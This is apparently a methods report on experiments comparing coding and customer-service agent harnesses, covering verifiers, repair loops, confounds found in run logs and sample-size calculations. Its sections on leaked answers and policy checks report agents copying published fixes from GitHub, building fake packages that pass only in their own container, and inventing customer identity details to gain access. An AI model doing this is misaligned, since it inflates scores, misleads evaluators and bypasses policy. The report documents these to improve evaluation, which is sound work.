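*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found more favourable results for repair with newer models. On HumanEval, another set of short programming problems, up to five rounds of repair matched or beat five independent programs for three of four models and used 11–54% fewer tokens. In Verma's experiments, by contrast, fresh attempts used 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens than the other methods. The stopping rules might explain some of this difference. Both repair and fresh attempts can stop at the first program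 that passes, but an experimenter who always draws all five programs overstates how many tokens fresh attempts need.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* also used a temperature of zero for repair and 0.8 for the independent programs. Temperature controls how much a model's output varies, so the comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of randomness. The results are still compatible with Verma's, because a stronger model may be better at using an error message. Verma's result may not apply to a current agent, so an experiment on one should include both the fresh attempts and the placebo.

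### A verifier that runs after the task has ended

The retail experiments in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* included a condition with a verifier but no plan. After each conversation, the same model that had served the customer read up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and accepted or rejected the result. The verifier couldn't query the shop's database, so it belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder. The condition has 229 runs across six models and 16 tasks.

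| Result according to the oracle | Runs | Rejected by the verifier | Not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92 | 16 (17%) | 76 |
| Wrong | 137 | 83 (61%) | 54 |

A false pass is a wrong result that the system accepts as finished. Of the 54 wrong results that were not rejected, six came from runs that did not end normally, which leaves 48 false passes, or 20.96% of all runs. If the system had ignored the verifier, the same runs would have produced 131 false passes, or 57.21%. The comparison is clean because each run is its own control.

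The verifier can't raise the success rate, because it runs after the agent has finished and the oracle has set the score. A rejection doesn't reverse a mistaken refund or send the agent back to work. The success rate was 40.17% in this condition and 37.87% in Minimal, the condition with no added components, but the verifier can't have caused that difference. The verifier lowers the rate of results that are both correct and accepted from 40.2% to 33.2%, but it raises the share of accepted results that are correct from 41% to 61%.

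The pooled rates also make the verifier look better at distinguishing correct results from wrong ones than it was. The weaker models produced mostly wrong results and rejected most of them, while the stronger models produced more correct results and rejected few results, correct or wrong. The model-level figures imply that Qwen Turbo and GLM-4-Flash made 54 of the 83 correct rejections, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected only 2 of its 18 wrong results. If each model had rejected its correct results as often as its wrong ones, the verifier would have rejected about 39 of the 92 correct results. It rejected 16, so it did distinguish between them, but the gap between the rejection rates for wrong results (61%) and correct results (17%) partly reflects the mix of models.

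In the small airline pilot, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong results (25 of 41), but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones. At that rate, an airline using it would withhold a large share of correct results, although 17 runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

To turn rejections into successes, the harness would have to restore the database and try again. With the retail verifier's pooled rates and an agent that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, the formula above gives a success rate of 43% with up to three attempts. With unlimited attempts, the rate rises only to 47%, because the verifier would sometimes accept a wrong result before it accepted a correct one.

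### Adding repair, and adding everything

Zhang, Xu and Chen also tested an evaluator that checks the agent's responses during the run and can have the agent repair them. Unlike the terminal verifier, it can change the outcome.

| Condition | Runs | Success (%) | False passes (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 235 | 37.87 | 58.30 | $0.0136 |
| Evaluator with repair | 235 | 36.17 | 57.02 | $0.0268 |
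| Terminal verifier | 229 | 40.17 | 20.96 | $0.0164 |
| Full bundle | 142 | 35.92 | 18.31 | $0.0739 |

The evaluator roughly doubled the cost and barely changed the success rate. When Zhang, Xu and Chen matched runs on tasks that change the shop's records and gave each model equal weight, the evaluator appeared to raise success by 4.3 points. In the same analysis, the terminal verifier, which can't affect success, appeared to raise it by 6.6 points, so noise alone could easily produce a gain of 4.3 points.

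Most of this noise comes from one model. Claude Haiku succeeded in none of its 11 Minimal runs, 4 of 10 with the terminal verifier and 6 of 13 with the evaluator. Since the terminal verifier can't have caused Haiku's four successes, the lack of any in the Minimal condition was probably due to bad luck or a different mix of completed tasks. For the other five models, the success rate with the evaluator averaged about 4.6 points below Minimal. Repair was especially wasteful with GLM-4-Air, which used more than five times as many tokens, and a quarter of its runs no longer ended normally.

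The full bundle adds a supplied plan, evaluation and repair, memory, rules for coordinating tools, and the terminal verifier. It had the fewest false passes even though its verifier rejected only 38 of its 91 wrong results, or 42%, compared with 61% when the verifier worked alone. Another 27 wrong results didn't count as false passes because the runs never reached a normal ending. The bundle's success rate is hard to compare with the others because many runs are missing, and GLM-4-Air contributed only six.

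In the matched analysis, the verifier alone reduced the false-pass rate by 48.4 percentage points for an extra 0.8 cents per run, and the bundle reduced it by 49.8 points for an extra 9.5 cents. A team that mainly wants to avoid false passes therefore has little reason to pay for the whole bundle. Zhang, Xu and Chen also put a dollar value on each condition, but they count a correct result as a success even if the verifier withholds it. Treating those results as lost would reduce the verifier's value from about $0.96 to about $0.35 per run if a false pass costs $2, but would make little difference if a false pass costs $200.

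To support the Binding Constraint Thesis, Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite another set of changes, which raised a score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%. The set combined verification with changes to the prompt and to the software between the model and its tools, so verification's share of the gain is unknown.

### Checks before each action

A checker can also intervene before an action takes effect. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with the same tools and written policy in every condition. The baseline agent acts directly. In the second condition, a planner proposes the next move, an actor writes the action and a verifier accepts or rejects it, all using the same model. The actor gets up to three attempts, and if the verifier rejects all three, the harness runs the last one anyway. The third condition adds the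 policy's rules to the verifier's prompt.

| Model and tasks | Baseline success (%) | Planner and verifier (%) | Verifier also given rules (%) | Token use compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 2.7–2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.0–2.2× |

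Success barely changed, while token use at least doubled. The second condition adds both a planner and a verifier, but the last two conditions differ only in the verifier's prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of that prompt. Success changed by at most 2 points when the verifier was given rules that the agent already had.

The verifier was also meant to prevent policy breaches, and it helped a little with those. With GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without a breach rose from 0.7% to 5.3%. With GPT-OSS-20B, it stayed below 1% throughout. Many breaches involved invented customer details. In one baseline run, the customer was reluctant to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system granted access. A verifier that only reads text can't easily determine where an identifier came from, so Sah and colleagues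 propose a programmed check that it came from an earlier tool result.

Sah and colleagues conclude from the low success rate after a rejection that agents recover poorly, but that rate mostly reflects how hard the tasks were for these models. Runs with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

Allowing more retries would have raised costs without helping much. Over 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections contained a single rejection, and only 28 reached the limit of three. In those 28, the verifier gave the same reason each time and the actor made no progress, and only one of the affected runs succeeded.

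Checking each action before it is taken can help more when the check supplies new information. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) reports that success rose by 2–7% when a verifier used feedback from a simulated environment to test whether each action was physically possible. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The gain includes the value of the feedback, so a comparison of orchestration would need a baseline agent that could get the same feedback before acting.

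## What run logs reveal about hidden differences between conditions

All the experiments described so far rely on their conditions differing only as the experimenter intended. Run logs, the step-by-step records of what each agent did, often show other differences. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records every model call, tool call, error, delay and token count, along with the operation that triggered each step. With this record, an experimenter can tell whether a run failed because of a bad plan or a crashed server, which the final score doesn't show.

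A log audit can prove that a confound occurred in one experiment, but it rarely shows how common the confound is, partly because researchers tend to publish the striking cases. Kapoor and colleagues, who give one of the few rates, found that agents on three benchmarks hit a fault in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They couldn't tell how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have completed.

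Faults that affect every condition equally do little harm to a comparison. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents (rank correlation 0.958). The cases below are more serious because each can favour one condition.

### Unused tools

Jarmak dropped one task after an agent spent 41 turns on it without calling the tool under test. The task had passed every check made before the run, so the problem showed up only in the log. Tasks like this pull the measured effect of a tool towards zero, which understates what the tool adds when agents use it. If a tool adds 10 points on 60 tasks and agents ignore it on another 40, the average gain across all 100 is 6 points.

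Dropping the tasks on which the agent didn't call the tool, after the runs are done, can bias the estimate in either direction. In the earlier example, an agent called a useless tool only in successful runs, so the tool looked helpful. Suppose instead that the agent calls the tool only when stuck. It gets stuck at random in half its runs and succeeds in 20% of those runs and 80% of the others, so its overall success rate is 50% with or without the tool. If the experimenter keeps only the tasks on which the agent called the tool, the success rate is 20% with the tool and still 50% in separate runs without it, so the useless tool appears to lower the success rate by 30 points.

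Jarmak recommends fixing the exclusion rule before anyone sees the outcomes. This prevents the experimenter from choosing a convenient rule, but it wouldn't remove the 30-point error, because the agent's use of the tool still depends on how the scored run went. Choosing tasks from separate pilot runs, as described earlier, avoids the problem.

Logging only "tool enabled" also leaves out too much. Jarmak would record each call's arguments, how much text it returned, when that text reached the model, and whether the agent without the tool could get the same information another way. Jarmak's team ran two studies of whether retrieval tools help agents and got opposite answers. The studies differed in how the team chose tasks and how strictly it required agents to use the tool. Jarmak presents this as an illustration, not as evidence of what caused the disagreement.

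### Time limits

An agent may have written a correct solution by the time the harness stops it. Arjmandi cancelled runs after 20 minutes and graded whatever code was there. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 passed. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the limit in 32 runs and passed 11 of them, while the vendor's harness reached it in one run, which failed.

Under a plan written before the experiment, a timeout would have counted as a failure, and deepagents would have lost 11 successes in 160 runs, or 6.9 points. The vendor's harness would then have led by about 5.6 points instead of trailing by 1.25. Grading the code at the cutoff suits someone who will review it whenever time runs out, while counting a timeout as a failure suits someone who needs the agent to finish unattended. The choice can change which harness wins, so it makes sense to report both scores.

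The way timeouts are scored also matters when comparing models. Dan and colleagues gave agents 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 runs, 65 of which still passed. Counting those 65 as failures would have cut the model's score from 94.9% to about 85%.

In their comparison of three harnesses, Dan and colleagues reran any attempt that reached the time limit without a passing grade, and counted the second result. They applied this rule to every combination of model and harness, but it favours slow combinations because they run out of time more often and so get more retries.

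Experimenters can also recalculate the result with timeouts treated differently to see how much the choice matters. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, treats runs that reached a five-minute limit as missing in one analysis and scores infrastructure failures as unsolved in others. The recalculated differences were all compatible with chance, with p-values of 0.34 or more. But treating timeouts as missing affected 123 runs in one comparison and only 34 to 37 in three others. This treatment is risky when timeouts are so unevenly spread, because slow runs probably include many of the hardest tasks.

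### Memory, software and servers

Computer resources can also affect what an agent can do. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, Anthropic) describes six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the model, harness and tasks held fixed. The strictest setting gave each task its recommended memory and stopped the task's container (the isolated environment it runs in) as soon as it exceeded that amount. The loosest setting had no cap.

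| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount as a hard limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Change within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline (p < 0.01) |

Between the last two settings, errors fell by 1.6 points but success rose by nearly 4, so fewer crashes can't account for the whole gain. Extra memory also made some methods possible. On a task that required fitting a statistical model, some agents began by installing a large set of data-science packages, which worked under generous limits but ran out of memory under tight ones. An agent that wrote the mathematics from scratch could still have solved the task under the tight limits.

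A tight memory limit is likely to hurt agents with tools more than a model that answers in one reply. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that 98.5% of sudden increases in memory use occurred during tool calls, such as running tests or installing packages. The limit can therefore make tools look less useful than they are. It can also penalise a harness that runs more tests, even when all the harnesses have the same tools.

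The effect varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench 2 after removing the limits on memory and agent time, mostly from a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out. Installing software, waiting for the model's server and retrying failed requests all counted against the same time limit as solving the problem, so a slow server can make a retry rule look worse than it is.

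Segato recommends guaranteeing a task a set amount of memory and stopping it only at a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Terminal-Bench used this calibration method for version 4.0 and now allows eight hours per task. Its versioning rules require new runs whenever the agent's resources change, so nobody should compare a new condition with an old baseline that had less memory.

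Installed software can also differ between conditions. In the three-harness experiment by Dan and colleagues, Pi and OpenCode gave agents a version of Node (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) that differed from the grader's. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a module with its version and the grader then crashed, which counted as a failure. None of these trials involved mini-SWE-agent.

Crashes affected 13 of 5,778 trials, including five with Kimi K3 in Pi. If all five would otherwise have passed, they account for 0.8 points of Pi's 1.5-point deficit against mini-SWE-agent. Dan and colleagues graded these runs in the containers the agents had used. Grading only the code changes in a fresh container, as they did for their main results, would probably have prevented the crashes.

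The model can change during an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, a company that hosts models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name that users request. If an experimenter runs one condition before such a change and another after it, the results reflect the change of model as well as the difference between harnesses. Alternating the conditions within the same hours spreads these changes more evenly between them, along with busy periods, when a provider may reject requests. Some harnesses don't report such rejections, so the grader records a wrong answer. A team of agents that makes more requests at once is probably more exposed to this error than a single agent.

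### Leaked answers

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution may be on the public web or in the project's stored history. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a larger audit. An auditing model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without access to the pass/fail results. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. Blocking access to the web and the project history lowered the score from 87.1% to 73.0%.

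The 63% overstates how much retrieval inflated the score. It corresponds to about 55% of all tasks, but the score fell by only 14.1 points without web access, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without the published fix. Even the 14.1-point drop may overstate leakage, because blocking the web also removes legitimate help, such as documentation.

A model without tools can't benefit from this kind of leakage, because it can't open a web page or read the project's history. It may remember a fix from training, but so may the same model with tools. Tools will therefore appear to add 14.1 points more when the web and history are open than when they are closed, whatever the bare model scores.

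Leakage can also distort comparisons of orchestration even when every condition has the same tools. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. That instruction could raise the score by encouraging the agent to look for the published answer. Blocking the same sources in every condition removes that advantage.

Correcting the scores sometimes barely changes the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrects its results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, after an improved check found more unintended solutions. The single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% and the multi-agent score from 82.62% to 82.07%, so the multi-agent lead rose only from 7.9 to 8.1 points.

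On AssistantBench, another set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had located the official answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, or in a research paper. Their log analysis also showed that the example conversations supplied with τ-bench's few-shot agent for airline tasks included items from the test set. They discovered this after spending about $1,000 on the evaluations, and discarded the results. Such a leak doesn't require any tool, and it inflates scores only in the condition that includes the examples.

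A memory component can create a similar leak if it stores correct answers during earlier runs. Jarmak points out that freezing the memory before the final test doesn't help, because the answers are already in it.

Blocking web access inside the container may not be enough, because some harnesses run their search tools elsewhere. Dan and colleagues disabled those tools too and allowed the container to contact only the model's server. When some agents couldn't download a package, they made a fake version that passed in their own container but failed in a fresh one. A model without a shell couldn't have gained points this way either.

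### Refusals and scoring errors

In *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a tool interface made models refuse some questions. A safety tester who records such refusals as wrong answers could mistake refusal for a lack of ability.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools. With tools, it refuses 20 and answers 56 of the other 80 correctly, so the tools appear to lower its score by 4 points. If it had answered 44 of those 80 correctly without tools, then the tools produced a net gain of 12 correct answers on the questions it attempted, and the refusals lost 16 that it had previously answered correctly. Comparing 56 out of 80 with 60 out of 100 would be misleading, because the refused questions may have been unusually easy or hard. The experimenter should compare both conditions on the same 80 questions and report the refusals separately.

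An agent can also do the work correctly and lose credit because the scoring software grades the wrong output. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, compared rules for choosing which patch to grade. One rule gave priority to the patch an agent had explicitly submitted. On 178 tasks, switching to that rule lowered the original agent's score by 3.7 points but left a fine-tuned agent's score unchanged, because the fine-tuned agent seldom wrote a separate patch file. The fine-tuned agent therefore gained 3.7 points relative to the original, although neither agent's work had changed. Many of the submitted patches failed to apply to the code, and a more tolerant method recovered about half of those.

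Conflicting instructions can have a similar effect. Under AssistantBench's instructions, an agent should leave its answer blank when it can't find the information, but Kapoor and colleagues found that the harness's instructions required it to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models explained in the answer field why they hadn't answered, and the grader marked this wrong. A harness without the conflicting instruction would have had an advantage unrelated to its search or planning.

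Scoring errors can raise a score too. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined the original grader for their trade-data task. It checked a submission's format and the agent's own account of its work. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, and an empty file scored 0.648 if it came with well-formed metadata and a tidy log. The grader also gave credit for logging a retry, whether or not the retry recovered any data, so a harness could gain points by keeping better logs. Comparing the submitted records with the true ones removes this advantage.

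### Unequal tuning

Developers often spend weeks improving a new harness, then compare it with a baseline on default settings. This favours the new harness even if its central idea adds nothing, because its score also reflects better prompts and settings. When Kapoor and colleagues compared specialist harnesses with their generalist harness, the specialist scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The CORE-Bench specialist had prompts written for that kind of task, so its advantage can't be credited to its loop alone.

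Keeping the best of many prompts or settings inflates the score by chance, as does choosing the best of several harnesses. The final run logs may not show this, because the tuning happened earlier. Jarmak therefore recommends recording how many configurations each side tried, how the team chose the winner, and how much computing the search used. The team should also set aside some tasks before tuning begins. Even a breakdown of scores by type of task can help developers tune towards the test, so they should see only the results agreed in advance. The baseline still needs a comparable amount of tuning, because setting tasks aside doesn't make up for neglecting it.

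### Faulty cost records

Arjmandi's double counting of cached tokens, described earlier, can be recognised in the records because the sharе of tokens read from the cache never exceeds 50%, however much the agent uses the cache. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 tokens, of which 900 come from the cache and 50 are being stored there for later. The faulty software added the 950 to the 1,000 and recorded 1,950 tokens, so the share read from the cache appeared to be 46% instead of 90%. All four models that ran in deepagents had recorded shares of 47% to 49%, while the vendors' harnesses had 94% and 97%.

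The provider's bill is an independent check on logged costs. Arjmandi originally recorded $2,189 of spending on the OpenAI account, but the account balance had fallen by only $554. The corrected estimate was $543. On the Anthropic account, the corrected estimate was still 29% below the bill, probably because of the runs that ended without a usage record. A log can therefore overstate the cost of one harness while omitting part of another's.

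Kapoor and colleagues disclose a related error in their own results. SWE-Agent used cached tokens, but their calculations charged those tokens at the full price. This overstates the cost of SWE-Agent, the specialist, so it may exaggerate the saving from the generalist harness on programming tasks. Researchers can recalculate the cost without rerunning the agents if they keep the raw usage record for every call, with cached tokens listed separately.

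### Signs and remedies

| Confound | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unused tool | No calls, or the same information obtained another way | Choose tasks from pilot runs, then keep every scored run |
| Time limit | One condition reaches the limit far more often | Raise the limit and report results under both scoring rules |
| Memory limit | The system stops tasks during tool calls | Give all conditions the same guaranteed memory and a higher ceiling |
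| Different software | The grader crashes with only some harnesses | Match versions and grade in a fresh container |
| Changing model or server | A new model identifier, or rejected requests | Alternate conditions and apply one rerun rule |
| Leaked answers | Visits to the task's repository or answer page, or test items in the prompt | Remove test items, close the same sources everywhere and rerun |
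| Refusals caused by tools | The model refuses only when tools are present | Count refusals separately and compare the same questions |
| Scoring errors | Correct work with a score of zero, or invented work with a high score | Use one extraction rule and compare results with the true answer |
| Unequal tuning | Often none, so check the development history | Give both sides similar tuning and test on untouched tasks |
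| Faulty cost records | Totals disagree with the provider's bill | Recalculate from raw usage and report missing records |

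## A worked design with fixed tools

Suppose a team maintains a coding agent that fixes bugs. The agent has a shell and a search tool, and the team wants to know whether planning, retries and verification would help. All three cost money, so the team decides that a component must raise the success rate by at least 5 percentage points to be worth keeping. Jarmak advises writing down such a threshold before the experiment, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

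### What stays the same

| Part | Setting in every condition |
|---|---|
| Model | One dated version, with the same reasoning effort and maximum reply length |
| Tool registry | A shell and a search tool, with identical descriptions and arguments |
| Permissions | Every copy of the model may read and change the project folder, and nothing else |
| Returned output | Up to 10,000 characters per call, with the middle removed from longer output |
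| Environment | A fresh container for each run, with the same packages and memory |
| Grader | Hidden tests, which run on the code changes in another fresh container |

The search tool covers the project's code and a stored copy of its documentation, but not the web, where the agent could find the published fix. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, left web search out of their harness for this reason. But their tools still included one that fetches a page by its address, so leaving out search may not be enough.

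Blocking the network is safer than relying on a restriction in the prompt. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. They discarded those results and enforced the restriction at the network instead.

A blocked network can also break a tool. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time an agent needs it, so its search tools failed offline until Liu and Han installed the program in advance. The team should call every tool once in the final environment before the experiment starts. Some tasks also need the internet for setup or grading, so Dan and colleagues open the network for those two phases and restrict it while the agent works.

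### The eight conditions

Each component needs a definition that works whether the other two are on or off.

| Component | What the harness does when it is on |
|---|---|
| Planning | Asks for a plan before the first action, lets the model update it through `update_plan`, and adds the current plan to every prompt |
| Retries | Runs the project's visible tests when an attempt ends. If any fail, the model sees its patch and the test output and gets one more attempt. The harness submits the version that passes more tests |
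| Verification | Has a second copy of the model review the changes when the agent says it has finished. The agent sees the comments and can keep working within its original step limit |

The planning component follows the one that Fan and colleagues tested. To switch it off, they removed the instructions, the reminder, the repeated plan and the `update_plan` tool together. The retry rule and the reviewer use only the shell, the search tool and the visible tests, which the plain agent also has.

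Three on/off settings give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The scores are invented.

| Condition | Planning | Retries | Verification | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | 50 |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | 52 |
| 3 | Off | On | Off | 54 |
| 4 | Off | Off | On | 53 |
| 5 | On | On | Off | 55 |
| 6 | On | Off | On | 54 |
| 7 | Off | On | On | 61 |
| 8 | On | On | On | 63 |

All eight conditions attempt the same tasks, in random order and within the same hours. Each task must also start from the same code in every condition. Jarmak had to abandon the pairing in one planned experiment because only one of the two conditions altered the project before the agent saw it.

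With three components, each main effect averages four differences, one for each setting of the other two:

Planning = [(52 − 50) + (55 − 54) + (54 − 53) + (63 − 61)] / 4 = 1.5  
Retries = [(54 − 50) + (55 − 52) + (61 − 53) + (63 − 54)] / 4 = 6.0  
Verification = [(53 − 50) + (54 − 52) + (61 − 54) + (63 − 55)] / 4 = 5.0

The interaction between retries and verification compares what retries add with and without the reviewer:

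Interaction = [(61 − 53) + (63 − 54)] / 2 − [(54 − 50) + (55 − 52)] / 2 = 8.5 − 3.5 = 5.0

Many textbooks halve this number, so a paper should print its formula.

Retries and verification both meet the 5-point threshold when judged by their main effects, but neither meets it when added alone to the plain agent. Retries add 4 points and verification adds 3, while the two together add 11, so the team should adopt both or neither. It would have missed this if it had only tested each component separately against the plain agent. Fan and colleagues varied planning and the set of tools separately from one reference configuration, so their results can't show whether planning matters more to an agent with fewer tools.

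### Three extra conditions

The first extra condition replaces the plan with a sham, to separate the value of the plan from that of extra writing and rereading. The harness makes the same requests and repeats the same amount of text, but the model summarizes the fault report instead of listing steps. If this agent solved 51% of tasks, compared with 52% for planning alone and 50% for the plain agent, there would be little sign that the steps themselves helped. This is a demanding control because a summary may also help the model.

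The second is a control for retries. It is identical to condition 7 until the visible tests fail, so the team can branch both versions from the same saved first attempts. When the tests fail, the harness restores the original code and starts again without showing the model its first patch. Both versions have the same budget after the first attempt, so the control can restart more than once if each attempt uses little of it. Suppose the control solves 60% of tasks and condition 7 solves 61%. Then 7 of the 8 points that retries added to condition 4 would come from having another chance, whether or not the model saw its mistake.

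The third is an anchor, a plain agent without tools. It receives the fault report and as many project files as fit in its context window, and it writes a patch. If it solves 18% of tasks, the plain agent with tools is 32 points better. That gap combines the value of the tools, the loop and the extra information, so the anchor isn't used to estimate the main effects.

### Checks before scoring

The program that starts each run should enforce the list of permitted tools. *Same model, sixteen harnesses, two tasks*, an experiment with an open model, does this so that no harness can gain a tool by accident. Every harness in it also submits its answer through the same tool, so differences in answer format don't affect the score. But the permitted tools differed between harnesses, and one could read a whole web page while another could only select parts of it. The team needs one list for all eight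 conditions, with `update_plan` as the only addition. It also has to check for information that reaches a harness by routes other than its tools. One harness in that experiment retried only after the grader had rejected its first answer, so it received information from the grader that the others did not.

The team should log how often each condition used the shell and the search tool, and how often each component did anything. If the visible tests fail after only 4% of first attempts, retries can't add more than 4 points, and a small pilot would reveal this before the team pays for the full experiment. A search tool that crashes in only some conditions would be a confound, but more searches in the planning conditions would not, because better searching may be how planning helps.

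One spending cap should cover every model call in a run, including the reviewer's. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same cap for two harnesses, $3 per task on SWE-bench Verified and $5 on SWE-bench Pro. But *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limits mini-SWE-agent to 120 commands and $5 per turn, while giving OpenCode only a time limit. Liu and Han's step limit counted only the main conversation and left out calls by sub-agents. The team can avoid both problems by placing the cap in the software that forwards requests to the model. It should use the pilot to set a cap that few runs reach, since a tight cap would penalise the conditions with more components.

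The team writes its exclusion rules before the first scored run:

- A run that reaches a step, time or spending limit counts, and the grader tests whatever code is there.
- If the machine or the model provider fails, the run gets one rerun. If that fails too, the task leaves all eight conditions.
- A run stays in even if the agent ignored a tool or wrote a useless plan.

The second rule matters because conditions with more components make more requests, so they have more chances to hit a fault. Dropping failed runs separately for each condition would leave the eight scores covering different tasks.

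### How many tasks

Take two conditions and give each task +1 if only the first condition solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is d, the difference in success rates. Let p be the share of tasks on which the conditions disagree. The average of the squared numbers is then p, so their variance is p − d². To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the team needs about

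n ≈ 7.85 × (p − d²) / d²

tasks. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution's cut-offs for the 5% and the 80%. With p = 0.20 and d = 0.05, n is 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620. The table gives rounded results.

| Share of tasks that disagree (p) | To detect 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1,130 | 400 | 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,740 | 620 | 150 |
| 0.30 | 2,610 | 935 | 230 |

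Published comparisons give a range for p. Dan and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent and Pi disagreed on 36 of 642 tasks with GLM-5.3 (6%) and on 91 with Inkling (14%). *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents chains of successive requests on one project, reports disagreement on 10% to 33% of chains. A value of 0.20 is a reasonable first guess, which should be replaced with the pilot's estimate.

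The formula slightly understates the detectable difference. For 447 tasks and p = 0.14, it gives 4.9 points, whereas Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2. Adding about a tenth more tasks makes up for this. The formula fails when there are very few tasks. For 45 tasks it gives 14.4 points, which is impossible if the conditions disagree on only 14% of tasks. The exact McNemar's test can't give a significant result with fewer than six disagreements, even if all of them favour the same condition. Liu and Han calculate that, at this rate of disagreement, 45 tasks never give more than a 62% chance of detecting a difference.

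The formula applies to comparing two conditions. A main effect averages four such comparisons, so its standard error is about half as large if the disagreements are mostly due to chance. The interaction's standard error is about the same as that of a single comparison. With 620 tasks and p = 0.20, the 95% intervals are roughly ±1.8 points for a main effect and ±3.5 for the interaction. In the invented data, retries and verification clearly help, and the interaction is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

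### Rerun noise and repeated runs

In Liu and Han's study, rerunning the same condition typically changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks, the same share as swapping the harness. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reported the same result from an earlier version of the study, which had five models instead of seven. If 13% of outcomes change between two runs of the same condition, the difference in their success rates has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points on 45 tasks and 1.7 on 445.

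Even on a large task set, a difference that is significant in one run can lose significance when runs are combined. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, Liu and Han's three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant difference after correction (p = 0.024). Over both runs the gap was 1.8 points, and no difference between the harnesses was significant. Scores in small experiments vary much more between runs. One harness in *Same model, sixteen harnesses, two tasks* solved 4 of 15 cases in one run and 9 of 15 in another, with the model's temperature at zero both times.

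The rerun rate shows how much of p is due to chance. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability q₁ in one condition and q₂ in the other, and the runs are independent. The probability that the two disagree is

q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁) = q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂) + (q₁ − q₂)²

The first two terms on the right add up to the average rerun rate of the two conditions, and the last is the squared difference between the conditions on that task. Averaged over tasks, p is the rerun rate plus the mean squared difference. Liu and Han found that p and the rerun rate were equal, so the harness explains almost none of the disagreement. They also found 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on the same task in both of its runs. The same harness won both runs in five cases, and each harness won once in the other seven, which is about what we would expect by chance.

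This equation also shows how much repeated runs help. If p is 0.20 and the rerun rate is 0.13, the mean squared difference is 0.07. Averaging k runs of each task divides the 0.13 by k but leaves the 0.07 unchanged, so detecting 5 points takes 620 tasks with one run each, about 415 with two, or about 350 with three. Total runs per condition rise from 620 to 830 to 1,050, so new tasks are a better use of money than repeats. But SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and a team that uses it can match the precision of 620 single runs by running about 415 tasks twice.

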